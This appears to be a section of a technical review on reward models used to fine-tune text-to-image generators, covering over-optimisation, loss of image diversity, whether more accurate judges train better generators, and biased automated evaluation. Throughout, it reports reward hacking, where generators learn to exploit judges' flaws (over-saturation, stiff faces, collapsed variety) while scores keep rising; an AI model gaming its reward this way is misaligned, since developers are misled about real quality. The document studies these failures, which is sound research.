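These averages include late checkpoints with visible damage, so the best checkpoints did better than average. Even so, the gains are small compared with the rise in the reward. DiT-Reward's average score for its own generator went from −0.94 to 5.06. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 6 points means people would choose the new image 99.8% of the time. The score kept rising after the outside ratings peaked.

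By about step 1,020, Yang and colleagues saw reward hacking in both the HPSv3 and DiT-Reward runs. Faces and objects had become stiff and front-facing, invented details had accumulated, and the images had converged on a few styles. The HPSv3 run also produced excessive saturation and contrast, and sometimes impossible colours and shapes. The DiT-Reward run kept the overall structure better, but its images had muted colours, unrequested faces, and a weaker match with the prompt.

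The similar timing doesn't show that the shared votes were responsible, because the two runs also shared the generator, the algorithm and the settings. The different faults are more informative, because if over-saturation came from the votes alone, DiT-Reward should have produced it too. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network pretrained to generate images provides stronger knowledge of structure, while one pretrained on language follows instructions better. With only one run per judge, this remains a plausible guess.

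Over-saturation recurs with the HPS family. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2, the images collapsed into severe over-saturation around step 160 while the score kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward instead made the images unnaturally dark. Counting the Janus-Pro runs, three quite different generators have shown the same fault, so the judges are probably its source. The step numbers can't be compared across experiments because the batch sizes and learning rates differ.

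### Earlier cases

Researchers have reported such faults since the training methods first appeared. Hong and colleagues cite the original 2023 work on DRaFT, which found that fine-tuned generators sometimes lost variety and produced visual patterns specific to the reward. According to *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), a generator that DRaFT's developers trained on the aesthetic score produced very similar, high-scoring images.

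Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, tested how well four judges separated good images from bad ones. They generated 27,500 images with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and three people marked each one as a good or bad match for its prompt. On prompts that asked for a number of objects, such as "four deer", a good image outscored a bad one 73% of the time with PickScore, 66% with ImageReward, 60% with CLIP and 57% with BLIP-2.

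Fine-tuning the generator for too long on any of these judges reduced both prompt faithfulness and image quality. In best-of-N selection, the images that BLIP-2 selected also got worse as N rose from 16 to 64 and then 256. Some of the images that ImageReward selected showed objects only partly in the frame.

The evidence for this decline consists of sample images. Kim and colleagues asked people to compare fine-tuned generators, but only at one checkpoint per run. They picked the checkpoint where the most images outscored the base model's according to the reward model itself, taking the earliest if there was a tie. A reward model that is being exploited can't show when to stop, so this method may well miss the best checkpoint.

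Kim and colleagues' human comparison confirms that one quality can rise at the expense of another. They adjusted a judge to match people's verdicts on prompt faithfulness, then used it as the reward for reinforcement learning. The resulting images were much more faithful than those produced by training on ImageReward or PickScore, but people rated them lower on quality. The researchers suspect this happened because the annotators focused on faithfulness when labelling the data.

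### Images that look alike

Long training can also make a generator's images less varied. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse, in which the images for a prompt become too similar. Diversity collapse can occur without semantic collapse, in which case each image looks fine on its own. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes nearly identical characters seen from nearly the same viewpoint.

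Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, measured the loss. These are their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, fine-tuned on PickScore with GRPO:

| Generator | PickScore, rescaled to 0–1 | Average difference between images | Effective number of distinct images | Coverage of the base model's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 | 1.00 |
| GRPO | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 | 0.07 |
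| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 | 0.08 |

All three measures of variety in the table fell sharply: DreamSim (a network that estimates how different two images look), the Vendi score and generalised recall. The KL penalty restored only about a tenth of the lost difference between images, and the result was almost the same with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A heavier penalty would presumably restore more but lower the reward somewhat.

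Diversity can collapse even if the judge makes no serious mistake. Suppose the base model draws a prompt in two equally good layouts, each half of the time, and the judge scores one of them 0.1 points higher. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.05, a fully optimised model draws the favoured layout $e^{0.1/0.05} \approx 7.4$ times as often as the other, or in 88% of images. With $\beta = 0.02$, its share is 99.3%. *DiverseGRPO* traces the problem to judges that score every image separately, so that an image's score does not depend on how many near-identical images the generator has already drawn.

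Liu, Li and colleagues also explain why the penalty may not protect rare images in practice. Written for a single prompt, the gradient of the usual objective is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\left(r(x) - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)\right]$$

The last term lowers the effective score of images that have become more common than in the base model and raises the score of those that have become rarer. But the average covers only images that the current generator generates. If a layout has fallen to one image in 10,000, its chance of appearing in a group of 16 is about 0.16%, so in nearly every update the term does nothing to restore it.

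The loss of variety matters to someone who asks for four versions of a logo and gets the same one four times. It also weakens best-of-N selection, which depends on differences between the candidates. Ordinary preference votes can't reveal the problem because each voter sees one image from each generator, so a generator's arena score can rise while its images become more alike.

### Finding the turning point

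If people's opinion of the images first rises and then falls, a developer needs to know where it peaks. The standard way to study this comes from research on language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) trained small reward models on comparisons labelled by a much larger "gold" model, which they used in place of people because human labels would have cost too much. They then optimised against the small models and tracked how the gold score changed.

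The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The following curves fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how fast it erodes (this $\beta$ is not the penalty weight). Each method has its own values for both. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

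Independent, normally distributed errors alone would never make stronger selection harmful, so Gao and colleagues conclude from the fall that their reward models must have had errors of some other kind.

The peak depends on how much preference data the judge has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, again used language models and a gold model. In their theory, $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ allow a gain roughly proportional to

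$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}}$$

and this form fitted their experiments closely. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 10%. The theory assumes that the judge's only handicap is a shortage of comparisons, so a bias that the voters share could lower the ceiling further.

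For an image generator, the curve would compare the judge's score with people's votes at several checkpoints. Here is an invented example:

| Rise in the judge's score | Predicted win rate against the base model | Win rate in people's votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 67% |
| 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 4 | 98% | 52% |
| 5 | 99% | 41% |

People like the images most at the checkpoint where the score has risen by 2 points, but by the last checkpoint they prefer the base model. The first two columns don't show either fact. A single human test can't show whether training has passed the peak either, because the win rate is 62% both at a point before it and at a point after it.

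Studies of image generators seldom measure the last column. This is how some of them checked their images:

| Study | Who or what assessed the images | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Eight automated scores | Throughout training |
| Kim and Sim | PickScore and ImageReward | Throughout training |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash | Every 60 steps |
| Ban and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Every 30 steps, up to step 150 |
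| Kim and colleagues | Three people per comparison | One checkpoint per run |

Kim and Sim saw other scores fall while HPSv2.1 rose, and Ban and colleagues found a similar decline in their preference-only runs, but both findings rely on automated judges. *Z-Reward* (2026), which describes a reward model of that name, reports a blind test in which people preferred the optimised generator to the one it started from. A single comparison can't show whether training stopped before or after image quality peaked.

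Cost only partly explains this. Gao and colleagues needed enough labels to fit curves for many reward models, but a developer with one training run needs far fewer. With about 800 votes per checkpoint, a drop of 5 percentage points between two checkpoints is twice its standard error. The 18 checkpoints in Yang and colleagues' experiment would need about 14,400 votes, a tiny fraction of those collected for HPDv3.

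The voters would need separate questions about prompt faithfulness and appearance, because overall votes can keep rising while faithfulness falls. Even then, their votes would not reveal the shift towards attractive faces, since people also prefer them. To detect a loss of diversity, voters would have to see several images for each prompt side by side.

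## Does a more accurate judge produce a better generator?

A more accurate judge is better at picking the best of several finished images, but it is less certain to be a better reward model. Only a few experiments address this, and most of them compare a handful of judges or use other automated judges to assess the generators.

### Six judges and six generators

The most direct test comes from Chen and colleagues, whose MJ-Bench measures judges' accuracy on separate qualities. They took six judges that did well on the benchmark and fine-tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each one's feedback, using DPO. Each generator then drew images for 100 prompts per quality, and people ranked the six results from 1 (best) to 6. These are the figures for alignment, with ties left out of the accuracy:

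| Judge | Accuracy | Place by accuracy | Average human rank of its generator | Place by human rank | Squared difference in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 70.1% | 1 | 2.35 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini Ultra | 69.0% | 2 | 2.54 | 3 | 1 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 67.6% | 3 | 3.05 | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 67.0% | 4 | 2.68 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 5 | 2.50 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.9% | 6 | 2.62 | 4 | 4 |

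Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If $d$ is a judge's difference in place and $n$ is the number of judges, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\cdot 24}{6\cdot 35} \approx 0.31$$

The same calculation for the other published figures gives very different answers:

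| Quality | Measure of the judge | Sum of squared differences | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Accuracy, ties excluded | 24 | 0.31 |
| Alignment | Accuracy, ties counted as errors | 40 | −0.14 |
| Safety | Accuracy, ties excluded | 6 | 0.83 |
| Safety | Accuracy, ties counted as errors | 28 | 0.20 |
| Bias | Share of near-equal scores (ACC) | 30 | 0.14 |
| Bias | Gini-based equality score (GES) | 16 | 0.54 |
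| Bias | Normalised dispersion score (NDS) | 6 | 0.83 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the human rankings largely follow the benchmark. That holds for safety if ties are excluded, and for one of the three bias measures, but hardly for alignment.

Six judges are too few to prove much. They can be ranked in 720 orders, and 21 of those (3%) have a correlation of at least 0.83 with any given order. For a correlation of at least 0.31, the share is 28%. The table also has seven correlations, so the chance that at least one would reach 0.83 by luck is higher than 3%.

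The treatment of ties matters most for safety. Gemini Ultra picked a winner in only about 14% of the safety pairs but was right in 95% of those, and people ranked the generator trained on its preferences the safest. If ties count as errors, Gemini Ultra ranks fifth of the six judges. But if a developer drops tied pairs from DPO training, a tie shrinks the training set without adding a wrong label. Accuracy without ties is then the more relevant figure, provided enough pairs remain.

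The human rankings also have limits. Ranks from 1 to 6 without ties would average 3.5, but the alignment ranks average 2.6 and the safety ranks 2.1, so people must often have given several generators the same rank. The order also depends on whether generators are compared by average rank or by share of first places. For alignment, InternVL's generator has the worst average rank but the third-largest share of first places, while Gemini Ultra's has the third-best average rank but the smallest share. Because people ranked only the six fine-tuned generators, the results don't show whether any of them improved on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5.

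Chen and colleagues repeated the training for three judges with DDPO, a policy gradient method. People ranked the generator trained on GPT-4o's feedback about the same with either method (an average rank of 2.20 with DPO and 2.28 with DDPO). With Claude 3 Opus, the average rank worsened from 3.00 with DPO to 5.17 with DDPO, so a single accuracy figure for Claude can't predict both results. Claude's single-image scores may have been the problem, because DDPO needs a score for each image, whereas DPO needs only the winner of each pair.

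These figures all come from the 2024 version of the paper, and the correlations apply only to them. For the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Chen and colleagues added composition and visualization to the benchmark. That version makes the same general claim about human evaluations.

### More votes behind the reward model

Ban and colleagues varied the amount of preference data behind their Arena reward model by saving it at four points during training. They used each version, together with the same checklist rewards, to fine-tune FLUX.2-dev. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each fine-tuned generator with the base model on 1,000 prompts.

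| Votes seen by the reward model | Approximate number of training updates | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 97 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 480 | 61.1% |
| 5.6 million | 5,400 | 64.2% |

With batches of about 1,000 pairs, the first row represents only ten updates, which is barely enough to train the new layer that produces the score. The jump from 53.7% to 60.7% may therefore reflect unfinished training as much as the value of more votes. Training four reward models to completion on datasets of different sizes would separate these two effects.

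The final win rate has a 95% confidence interval of 61.7% to 66.6%. If the other intervals are about as wide, the first jump is clearly larger than the sampling error, the step from 100,000 to 500,000 votes is indistinguishable from no change, and the last step is borderline. These intervals reflect only the choice of prompts, not variation between training runs, because Ban and colleagues ran each training once. They also report the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts, which somewhat inflates all four win rates.

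Ban and colleagues don't report the pairwise accuracy of the three earlier versions. Accuracy presumably rose with the number of votes and is the likely explanation for the results, but the experiment measures only how data and training affect the generator.

They also tried PickScore in place of their own reward model, with everything else in the recipe unchanged. The Arena model is far larger, with 27 billion parameters, and learned from several million more votes. Here are the win rates over the base model for two generators, according to two VLMs:

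| Generator | Assessed by | Trained with the Arena model | Trained with PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| FLUX.2-dev | GPT-5.4 | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| Ideogram-4 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 53.7% |
| Ideogram-4 | GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 52.5% |

On FLUX.2-dev, the two VLMs give opposite rankings of PickScore and the Arena model, and the confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. The Arena model is therefore not a clear winner there, even though it is much larger and was trained on far more data. On Ideogram-4, both VLMs rank the Arena model higher, though Gemini does so only by a small margin.

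### Picking the best of eight

The clearest evidence that a judge's accuracy matters comes from using judges to select outputs, without fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues tested whether a judge's accuracy on MMRB2 predicts how well it picks images. They had two generators, one stronger than the other, produce eight candidates for each prompt, and seven VLM judges chose among them in knockout tournaments. They repeated this for image editing, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning, and scored the winners for each task with the usual metric of an existing benchmark.

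For every task and generator, the Pearson correlation between a judge's accuracy and the score of the images it picked was above 0.8. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79%.

With only seven judges, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97. Finding it in all eight combinations makes chance a less likely explanation, but the results aren't independent because each combination used the same judges. All seven were general-purpose VLMs, so the test doesn't cover PickScore or HPSv3, which developers actually use for fine-tuning.

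The result is still plausible. If judges' errors are mostly random, more accurate judges should pick better images, as the best-of-N calculation showed. But in this test the judge only chooses among images the generator already produces, whereas fine-tuning gradually changes what the generator produces.

### Equal accuracy, different results

Two judges with the same accuracy can train generators of different quality. Wang and colleagues, who built the critique-writing judge RationalRewards, fine-tuned three generators with DiffusionNFT on each of three rewards:

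- RationalRewards, with 8 billion parameters and an accuracy of 64.2% on MMRB2's text-to-image pairs
- Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose VLM without preference training, with an accuracy of 64.1%
- MultiReward, the mixture of rewards that came with DiffusionNFT and includes PickScore and HPSv2

They scored the results on UniGenBench++, which covers ten categories such as layout, style and lettering. The table shows the average of the ten category scores, with the published overall score in brackets.

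| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.0 (61.0) | 60.1 (60.1) | 64.6 (66.5) | 67.9 (70.3) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.7 (60.7) | 59.6 (62.6) | 62.7 (66.7) | 65.8 (70.6) |
| Qwen-Image | 78.4 (78.4) | 75.6 (75.6) | 79.6 (80.2) | 81.1 (82.6) |

The published overall score and the average should agree, and for the untuned generators they do. For most of the fine-tuned ones, the published score is higher, by as much as 4.8 points, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why. The averages are therefore safer to use. With them, the gains are smaller but the order is the same for all three generators, with RationalRewards ahead of Qwen3-VL-32B by 3.3, 3.1 and 1.5 points.

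Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to more stable scores. An untrained VLM may give two similar images quite different scores, or score the same image differently when asked again, which adds noise to training. MMRB2 would not detect this problem because its VLM judges see both images at once, whereas the training reward is a score for one image. This explanation is consistent with Kao and colleagues' finding that a smaller Qwen model gave both images the same score in most MMRB2 pairs.

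However, the two judges are equally accurate only on MMRB2. On GenAI-Bench, RationalRewards scored 69.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B scored 66.9%, so greater accuracy could still explain part of RationalRewards' advantage in training.

Image editing shows how much the choice of test matters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the editing model FLUX.1 Kontext on three judges and scored the results on ImgEdit-Bench:

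| Judge | Accuracy on MMRB2 editing pairs | Accuracy on GenAI-Bench editing pairs | ImgEdit-Bench score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditReward | 67.2% | 65.7% | 3.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.3% | 76.3% | 3.67 |
| RationalRewards | 70.3% | 80.1% | 3.84 |

The untuned model scored 3.52. The judges' scores on MMRB2 predict the fine-tuning results almost perfectly. On GenAI-Bench, Qwen3-VL-32B scores nearly 11 points higher than EditReward, yet the two led to the same improvement. With only three judges, MMRB2's close match to the results could easily be luck.

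A generator's average score can also rise while its score on a particular quality falls. RationalRewards scores lettering separately, and training on it raised FLUX.1-dev's lettering score from 32 to 53 but lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's from 15 to 10. A generator that rarely draws legible text produces few good examples to reward, which may be why the lettering reward didn't help there. MultiReward lowered the style score of all three generators by 9 to 12 points. Ban and colleagues reported a similar loss with the DiffusionNFT mixture on FLUX.2-dev, where the trained generator won only 29% of comparisons with its base model.

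### Why accuracy is a loose guide

Benchmarks usually measure a judge's accuracy on images from generators other than the one being trained. Chen and colleagues, for instance, made the toxicity pairs for MJ-Bench with SDXL and then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5. Even a benchmark built from images by the generator being trained would go out of date as training changes the generator's output.

Accuracy also ignores the size of score gaps. Suppose a prompt has three possible layouts, equally common in the base model, with true qualities of 0, 1 and 1.1. One judge gives them exactly those scores and another gives them 0, 1 and 5. Both judges rank every pair correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%. With a KL penalty weight of 1, the ideal generator draws each layout in proportion to $e^r$:

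| Layout | True quality | Share after training on scores 0, 1, 1.1 | Share after training on scores 0, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| B | 1 | 40.4% | 1.8% |
| C | 1.1 | 44.7% | 97.6% |

Layout B is almost as good as C, but the second judge nearly eliminates B. Someone who measures only accuracy can't tell these judges apart.

Rare errors can do even more damage while hardly affecting a benchmark. Take a judge that is right on 90% of ordinary pairs but overrates a flaw found in 1% of images. If the benchmark draws its images at random, the share of pairs in which exactly one image has the flaw is

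$$2\cdot 0.01\cdot 0.99 \approx 2\%$$

Even if the judge gets every one of these pairs wrong, its accuracy falls only from 90% to about 88%. But if it overrates the flaw by 1 point and the KL penalty weight is 0.2, the share of flawed images after ideal training is 60%, as in the earlier calculation. A judge with 80% accuracy and purely random errors would score much lower on the benchmark but might well be safer to train on.

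A benchmark could partly fix this by including more pairs with known flaws. But its designers would have to guess which flaws a generator will learn to produce, and some may appear only during training.

### Judges that barely distinguish between images

Training with an accurate judge can also be slow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin and colleagues study how long language models trained with policy gradients take to raise the true reward by a given amount. They prove that if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the initial model produces, the objective is almost flat, and both the reward model's score and the true reward rise slowly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so a more accurate reward model can have a smaller spread of scores, and training with it can take longer to reach the same improvement.

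A small calculation shows how this could work for images. Suppose a generator can draw $K$ kinds of image for a prompt, all equally likely at first, and each has its own adjustable parameter $\theta_i$, with probability proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. Let $q_i$ be the true quality of each kind and $r_i$ its score. One small policy gradient step of size $\eta$ changes each parameter by

$$\Delta\theta_i = \frac{\eta}{K}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

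where $\bar r$ is the average score. The resulting change in average quality is approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)\,\Delta\theta_i = \frac{\eta}{K}\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,r) = \frac{\eta}{K}\,\mathrm{corr}(q,r)\,\sigma_q\,\sigma_r$$

The gain thus depends on how well the scores track quality and on how widely both vary. Here are two made-up judges:

| | True quality | Judge A's score | Judge B's score |
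|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of image | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second kind | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Third kind | 2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 100% | 67% |
| Covariance with quality | | 0.0067 | 0.33 |

Judge A makes no mistakes, but the first step with judge B improves quality 50 times as much.

This advantage depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides the scores by their spread, which removes $\sigma_r$ from the formula. Judge A's correlation with quality is 1 and judge B's is 0.5, so after the division judge A's first step is twice as good as judge B's. The proof for language models therefore doesn't carry over directly to Flow-GRPO or DiffusionNFT, which also rescales its rewards. But because judge A's spread is so small, dividing by it can create illusory advantages if the scores contain even slight errors.

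A large spread in scores doesn't guarantee good training either. Wang and colleagues report that EditReward's scores varied widely during training and that its reward curve was unstable. MultiReward's scores varied too little, in their view because it couldn't distinguish well between images from strong generators. The formula accounts for both cases, since variation in scores helps only to the extent that it follows image quality.

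The spread of a judge's scores also depends on the generator. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that different initial language models can need different reward models, because a reward model may separate one model's outputs clearly and another's hardly at all. For images, a judge that notices missing objects would give widely varying scores to a generator that often forgets them, and nearly constant scores to one that never does. Its accuracy on a fixed benchmark would be the same in both cases. To find out whether a judge suits a particular generator, a developer would have to use it to score several of the generator's images for each prompt and check whether people see the same differences.

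## Can the same kind of judge be trusted to evaluate the result?

After fine-tuning, developers usually use another automated judge to check whether the generator improved. This works if the judge makes mistakes equally often on both systems it compares. If it rejects good images or accepts bad ones more often for one system, it can exaggerate, hide or reverse the difference between them.

### One comparison, three answers

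*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compares two ways of getting a correct image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The first takes a single image from the public Flow-GRPO version (the "trained generator"), which was trained with the GenEval detector's scores as its reward. The second draws 16 images from the base model. A VLM, InternVL3.5-8B (the "picker"), then rates how likely each image is to match the prompt, and the highest-rated image is kept (the "pick").

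The 398 prompts use GenEval's templates, but none appeared in training. Of these, 258 contain harder combinations of objects the reward's detector can recognize, and 140 contain everyday objects it can't recognize.

Two automated judges assessed the images. The detector judge finds objects with OWLv2, a detector that was not used in training, and then applies GenEval's rules and its CLIP colour check. The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers separate questions about objects, counts, colours and positions. In the main test, which Bhatnagar fixed in advance, an image was correct only if both judges passed it. The trained generator was 9.3 points ahead on this test. It was 9.6 points ahead with the detector judge alone, but 2.0 points behind with the VLM judge alone.

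Bhatnagar then asked people to decide. For each prompt they assessed one pick and one image from the trained generator, without knowing which system had made it. They marked statements such as "the laptop is left of the pizza" as true or false, and an image was correct only if every statement was true. These are the results for the same 796 images:

| Assessed by | Picks that are correct | Trained generator's images that are correct | Trained generator's lead |
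|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | 5.5 points |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | 10.8 points |
| VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | −0.5 points |
| Both judges must agree | 58.0% | 68.1% | 10.1 points |

The detector judge reported about twice the lead that people saw, and the VLM judge reported none.

### How unequal errors change a comparison

Suppose a share $p$ of a system's images is correct. If a judge passes a share $s$ of the correct images and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the share it passes overall is

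$$p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

When $s$ and $f$ are the same for both systems, the measured lead is the true lead multiplied by $s-f$. As long as the judge passes correct images more often than wrong ones, it understates the lead but can't reverse it.

Bhatnagar's judges had different error rates for the two systems. The table below keeps people's verdicts fixed and changes only the error rates. Rows that start with "if" are calculations.

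| Judge | Correct images passed, trained / picks | Wrong images passed, trained / picks | Reported lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector judge, as measured | 89.7% / 78.9% | 9.4% / 13.6% | 10.8 points |
| If it treated the picks like the trained generator's images | 89.7% / 89.7% | 9.4% / 9.4% | 4.4 points |
| VLM judge, as measured | 95.0% / 95.0% | 18.8% / 34.7% | −0.5 points |
| If it passed 25% of the wrong picks | 95.0% / 95.0% | 18.8% / 25.0% | 2.4 points |
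| If it treated the picks like the trained generator's images | 95.0% / 95.0% | 18.8% / 18.8% | 4.2 points |

The VLM judge recognises correct images from both systems equally well, so the reversal comes entirely from the wrong ones. 29.6% of the picks are wrong, and the judge passes an extra 15.9% of these, which gives the picks 4.7 undeserved points. That is more than the 4.2 points by which the other system would otherwise lead. The detector judge rejects so many correct picks that it adds 7.6 points to the other system's lead.

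Requiring both judges to pass an image keeps most wrong images out, but it doesn't cancel these errors, because an image that the detector judge wrongly rejects still fails. The combined rule passes 87.4% of the trained generator's correct images but only 77.9% of the correct picks.

### Why the detector judge favoured the trained generator

The detector judge's unevenness comes mostly from prompts that ask for a colour. On those 167 prompts, it passed 81.8% of the trained generator's correct images and 60.7% of the correct picks. On the other prompts, the difference was 4.8 points.

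The detector judge and the training reward use the same CLIP colour classifier, so the generator may have learned to satisfy that specific classifier. To test this, Bhatnagar replaced the classifier with SigLIP, a similar network trained elsewhere. On the colour prompts, the gap between the two systems' correct images fell only from 22.8 to 20.6 points. In a repeat with new images, it fell from 23.1 to 12.6. The shared classifier therefore explains at most part of the bias.

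Both versions of the judge find each object and then name its colour, as the reward does. VLMs that judge colour from the whole image showed much less unevenness, or none that was clear. Bhatnagar suggests that the trained generator learned colours that object-by-object checks read easily, but did not test this. The trained generator's objects cover 17% of the image on average, compared with 30% for the base model's, so the simpler explanation that it draws larger objects is wrong.

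The training reward was the most biased judge. On the 258 prompts with objects the reward covers, it put the trained generator 16.7 points ahead, while people put it 5.8 points ahead. A developer who evaluated the generator with the same reward used to train it would have overestimated its lead nearly threefold.

### Why the VLM judge accepted wrong picks

Best-of-N selection favours images that the picker overrates, so a wrong image that beats 15 others probably has a fault the picker missed. A similar VLM is likely to miss it too.

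The picker and the VLM judge both contain a Qwen3 language model, which could have made them unusually alike. Bhatnagar therefore repeated the evaluation with Idefics3-8B, which uses Llama 3.1. This judge passed 32.2% of the wrong picks and 17.7% of the trained generator's wrong images. Qwen3-VL-32B, four times the size of the original judge, passed 33.1% and 14.6%. Switching to a different model family or a larger Qwen model did not solve the problem, and a stricter pass mark, which Bhatnagar tried on the newly drawn images, did not solve it either.

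Selection may not be the only cause. Prompts that ask for a position account for about 40 of the 118 wrong picks but only 11 of the trained generator's 96 wrong images. A judge that is bad at telling left from right would therefore favour the picks even if they were a random sample of the base model's images. On the 79 position prompts, people put the trained generator 36.7 points ahead, while the VLM judge put it only 6.3 ahead. Averaged over all 398 prompts, that gap is 6.0 points, which is the VLM judge's entire error on these images. In the repeat, it accounts for a little over half of the error. Comparing wrong picks with random wrong images from the base model on the same kinds of prompt would show how much selection contributes.

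### What the training achieved

The trained generator's average lead of 5.5 points comes from the position prompts. On the 319 prompts without a position, people found the picks 2.2 points better, a difference within the range of chance. For one position prompt, a green laptop left of a pink pizza, Bhatnagar found no correct image in 1,024 attempts by the base model. People checked only the images that both judges had passed, so they may have missed a correct one.

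Bhatnagar also asked how many images the base model must generate to match one image from the trained generator. The answer is about 7.5 when the same two judges choose from the base model's images and grade the choice. But when people graded the judges' choices from eight base-model images, those choices still scored 9.3 points below the trained generator's images. The judges had passed only 83.5% of the trained generator's correct images, which made its performance look easier to match.

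When people searched the base model's images themselves, they found a correct one among eight for 79.1% of the prompts, the same as the trained generator's rate for a single image. This result is weaker evidence because each person saw one prompt's images in a row, which may have made them more lenient. Even so, they found a correct image for only 52% of position prompts, compared with 92% for a single image from the trained generator.

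### How far these results extend

The reward in this study was a detector with fixed rules. A learned preference model such as PickScore or HPSv3 makes different errors, so the figures can't be applied to generators trained with one. The reasoning should still hold, because training on any judge favours images that the judge overrates. The labels also cover only whether an image matches its prompt, not how good it looks.

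People labelled images from only one base model. Bhatnagar ran the same automated comparison on FLUX.1-dev, where the trained version scored 9.2 points higher with the detector judge and 0.3 points lower with the VLM judge. Without human labels for those images, we can't tell which result is closer to human judgment.

Two researchers made nearly all the labels in the human checks, and most images have only one label. The two agreed on 98 of the 100 images that both had labelled from the original comparison, so careless labelling is unlikely to explain the results. But if both misread the rules in the same way, the error would not show up as disagreement.

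Bhatnagar added the human comparison after seeing the judges disagree. The repeat had its own plan, fixed before anyone drew the images, and people again found the trained generator ahead, by 6.5 points (95% interval 2.0 to 11.1). The lead was 10.3 points according to the detector judge and −3.5 according to the VLM judge. The evidence against the VLM judge is stronger than the evidence against the detector judge, whose error in the repeat could be due to chance and in the original comparison is no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

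### GenEval's drift from human judgement

Errors can also become unequal without any training on the judge, because generators change while the judge stays the same. In 2023, the original *GenEval*'s detector agreed with people on complex prompts much better than CLIPScore did. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used 23,226 human annotations to test whether the detector still matched people's judgement. Three people assessed each image from eight generators on all 553 GenEval prompts, answering separate questions about prompt faithfulness and quality to help them keep the two apart.

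| Generator | GenEval's score | People's score | GenEval minus people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | +2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | −3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | −5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | −7.4 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | −10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | −8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | −11.0 |
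| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | −17.7 |

GenEval scored Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 3.4 points below Bagel, while people scored it 5.4 points above. Marking every generator too low by the same amount would not have changed the ranking, but GenEval's errors vary between generators. Papers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points on this benchmark, much less than that variation.

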